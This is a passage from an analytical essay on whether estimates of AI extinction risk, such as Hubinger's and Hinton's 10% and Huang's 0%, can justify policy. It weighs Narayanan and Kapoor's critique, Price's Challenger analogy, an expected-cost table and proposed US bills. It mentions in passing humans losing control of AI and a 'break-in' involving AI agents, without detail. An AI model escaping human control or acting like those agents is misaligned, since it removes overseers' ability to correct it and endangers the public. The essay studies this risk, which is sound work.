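Few arguments deserve very high confidence. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors, mostly small, in about 11% of the statistical results. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. One safety argument for a particle collider put the yearly risk below 2 in a billion, but the argument had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be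 0.3%, over a million times that limit. Forecasts about AI rest on knowledge that is much less settled than particle physics.

The correction also lowers very high estimates. If an argument for a 95% risk has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed, the overall estimate falls to 77%.

One objection is that this reasoning would make people afraid of everything, since no argument can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two fears cancel. People who worry about AI have proposed a mechanism, so this reply does not answer their concern. A sceptic can still question the 2%, which is as much a guess as any of Carlsmith's inputs, and argue that the risk would be tiny even if the first argument failed.

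That would provide a second argument, which Ord and colleagues also recommend. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 5% chance of being flawed, both fail only 0.25% of the time. If the risk is 2% when both fail, this adds just 0.005 percentage points to the total. But the arguments have to be independent. The respondents in Field's survey who saw AI as a tool tended to think both that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. If they are wrong to see AI as a tool, both arguments could fail together.

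## Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Carlsmith and the superforecasters showed the steps behind their estimates, but the figures that made headlines in September 2026 came without any. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned the day before, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

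Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, then told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that assuming 1% would be very foolish, but he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate (NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). He has also called his own figure of 10–20% more of a gut feeling (NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the risk at 0% (The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026)). Huang complained, fairly, about Hinton's number that a claim does not become scientific because a scientist makes it, and Hinton answered, also fairly, that nobody can calculate such a risk, so confidence in zero is misplaced (Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams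 'AI godfather'* (2026)).

That autumn Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* because such estimates were influencing public debate more than ever. They argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates at all.

### Three ways to support a number

If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can answer only by pointing to past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that all three answers fail for forecasts of extinction from AI.

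They reject past cases because they think the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative lessons.

A Sherlock Holmes story illustrates how a theory can supply a probability. Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar on a particular night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The nearest real case is an asteroid strike. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur, and they can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big one must be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture. They can do this because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI also depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI.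 Some researchers have tried to date the arrival of very capable AI by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of the AI.

The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates at or very near zero. Participants' written reasons included the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it reflects special knowledge.

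The critics are right that none of these methods produces a trustworthy probability of extinction. But evidence can support a change in a probability even when nobody can justify the starting point. If the July break-in warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it should raise a person's odds by half, whether they started at 5% or 0.1%. The criticism applies much more to these starting probabilities than to the ratio, which people can debate by examining what the agents did.

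### Testing forecasters on rare events

Forecasters sometimes cite their track record as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one would believe a person's predictions about aliens just because that person had called elections correctly. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating very small risks.

To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the cautious forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, a common rule for grading forecasts, and around a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody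 could detect the exaggeration.

That conclusion is too strong because it assumes most test questions are about ordinary events. A test made up only of very unlikely events would work much faster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the forecaster is probably exaggerating. Such a test could reveal a general habit of overrating small risks, but a forecaster who passed it might still be wrong about AI.

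Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high numbers. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability *p* receives a penalty of −ln(*p*), which is infinite if *p* was zero. Someone torn evenly between 0.01% and 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%, even if a lower figure feels closer to what they believe. But 5% is also the correct probability for someone who gives the two figures equal weight, so the scoring rule doesn't distort the estimate in this case. A better reason to expect inflated estimates is that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce them.

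### What a government owes the public

The political part of the argument does not depend on scoring rules. A government that restricts people because of a probability owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, and it can give one only if the forecaster has explained the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this matters most when a policy imposes large burdens and some people bear much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would require companies and users to give up a definite benefit because of a speculative danger.

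Their position is narrower than the essay's title suggests. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they do not object to using extinction forecasts in research or to guide a company's private decisions. They accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningfully defined. (More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by results in graduate exams.) They support government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They think restricting AI development would probably make the danger worse, and they oppose it.

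They also doubt that numbers communicate well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Hinton more or less agrees about what the numbers are for. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he says the point of giving them is to tell people that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

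The press coverage in September supports their complaint. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) both gave the deadline as 2030.

### Whether a poor number is better than none

Much of this debate treats three questions as one: whether a number is accurate, whether it is better than having no number, and whether a state may impose burdens on people because of it. Shendruk calls Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign", which is fair. But she also treats extinction as a distraction from present harms such as scams and deepfakes, and that doesn't follow, because if the estimate is baseless, the size of the danger is still unknown.

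Professional forecasters usually defend such numbers by arguing that words are vaguer. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what phrases like "probably" and "almost certainly" meant, their answers varied widely. A politician who calls a risk "negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and nobody can later prove the politician wrong.

Numbers also make contradictions visible. Imagine a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These beliefs cannot all be right, since that route alone contributes

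0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Stated in words ("extremely unlikely, but a big attack would worry me"), the same beliefs would sound perfectly sensible.

A series of forecasts can also summarise confusing news. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, newspapers published confident articles on both sides of the question. On Metaculus, the combined probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting unusual events, but it applies only partly to extinction, because the Ukraine question was settled within months and the people who got it wrong found out.

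The economist Tim Harford looks for a way around that difficulty in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against what happens, and the results may be informative about the larger ones. The systems put the probability of an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

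Harford still doubts that trading such figures leads to useful discussion. He recalls planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machines would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly recommends examining the ways a catastrophe might happen and the assumptions behind any precise figure. Both criticisms are stronger against a bare 10% than against forecasts like Carlsmith's, which attach each probability to a stated step.

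Poor numbers are also a weak reason for reassurance. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader accepted their test that a policy should do good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why it should not also have to do good if the risk is high. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz has a similar difficulty. In her book *Prophecy*, quoted in The Irish Times, she takes the wide spread of predictions as a sign that people are clueless, but also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Favouring the superforecasters is a judgement about how large the risk is, and anyone setting priorities probably has to make one.

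### The warning before *Challenger*

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, thinks a danger can deserve serious attention long before anyone can reliably estimate its probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed such talk as fearmongering.

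His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues warned that the weather was too cold for the elastic seals in the booster rockets. They worked for Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100 for each launch. (Over the whole shuttle programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* included, so the engineers were about right.)

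Nobody had run large trials of shuttle launches in freezing weather, so the engineers' warning rested partly on judgement. NASA was still wrong to dismiss it. But the engineers had designed the part that worried them and could name the conditions in which it would fail. Price accepts that AI researchers have no such direct link to a technology that does not exist yet. Also, the case is famous because the warning came true, and few people remember launches that went well despite a warning.

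Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price treats warnings about AI as an emergency room treats chest pain, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss them. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, as a court puts it on the prosecution. These positions are more compatible than they look, because investigating a danger can reasonably require less evidence than restricting people because of it, just as police can open an investigation on much less evidence than a jury needs to convict.

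Price's principle faces an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments for AI safety on similar grounds. They argue that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it prevents all future lives, even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but relying on these disputed estimates weakens the reply. A safer reply is that nobody has an argument reliable enough to show that the risk *is* tiny.

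Price also suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. This is a cautious threshold for paying attention, but making it a condition for allowing development would amount to a ban, because no existing method could show that an advanced system meets it.

### When the number changes the decision

How accurate a probability must be depends on its use. In their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept calculations of expected loss for pandemics, but not for extinction from AI. They cite a 2019 report by a group that the World Health Organization and the World Bank convened, which estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost only $1–2 per person per year in most countries.

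The same kind of calculation can show when the disputed AI figures matter. A measure is worth its cost *C* if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of an AI catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, and *L* is the loss. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 800 million people and a government values each life at $1 million, so that *L* is $800 trillion. The table compares three imaginary policies, with invented costs and effects. The first costs $2 for each person alive.

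| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit if *p* is 0.1% | Expected benefit if *p* is 10% | Worth the cost if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and tested shutdown methods | $16 billion | 5% | $40 billion | $4 trillion | 0.04% |
| Long freeze on advanced AI | $20 trillion | 50% | $400 billion | $40 trillion | 5% |
| Freeze that makes things worse | $20 trillion | −10% | −$80 billion | −$8 trillion | never |

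The audits are worth paying for whether the probability is 0.1% or 10%, so a government could adopt them without deciding whose estimate is right. The freeze is worthwhile only above 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, so the decision would depend on which group the government believed. Hinton's bus analogy obscures how much the probability can matter. A passenger loses very little by refusing to board and would make the same choice at 1% as at 10%, but giving up advanced AI might mean losing a great deal.

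The table's third row matters just as much. If a freeze would drive development to less careful companies or countries, as its opponents fear, a higher probability of catastrophe is a reason *against* it. If the audits removed only 1% of the risk instead of 5%, they would no longer be worth their cost at a probability of 0.1%. People have argued far more about *p* than about *r*, although both have the same weight in the formula.

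Estimates of *p* also tend to include an assumption about policy. Another reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of an asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction from it is close to zero, but only because people would act, so the low number is no reason to do nothing. Many superforecasters gave low estimates for AI because they expected people to keep dangerous systems under control. A government that did less because of those estimates could make them too low.

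### Imposing costs on people who disagree

American lawmakers have proposed both light and heavy regulation of AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits of AI developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports on a much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence, freeze work on the most advanced systems until a new government department had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

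The less restrictive bills do not need a probability of extinction to justify them. Sponsors of another proposal, on monitoring AI agents, cited the Hugging Face break-in, which the public can read about and judge. Casar defended the ban partly by saying that the companies' own owners admit they are putting countless lives at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation is strongest against this appeal to testimony, because nobody should go to prison for 20 years over a 10% estimate that its supporters cannot explain.

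A drawback of their principle, however, is that it requires reasons from those who would restrict AI, when reasonable people can also object to a few companies endangering them without their consent. Véliz doubts the forecasts of doom, yet she makes a similar complaint in The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions, much as in the financial crisis of 2008. Leaving the companies alone is also a policy, and a government owes the public reasons for it. Better forecasts would not settle how to weigh a company's freedom against other people's safety, because that is a question of political principle.

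Officials may have to estimate the risk in any case. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and to apply that standard the secretary would have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Writing down a rough probability and the reasons for it would at least give the company, the courts and the public something to challenge.
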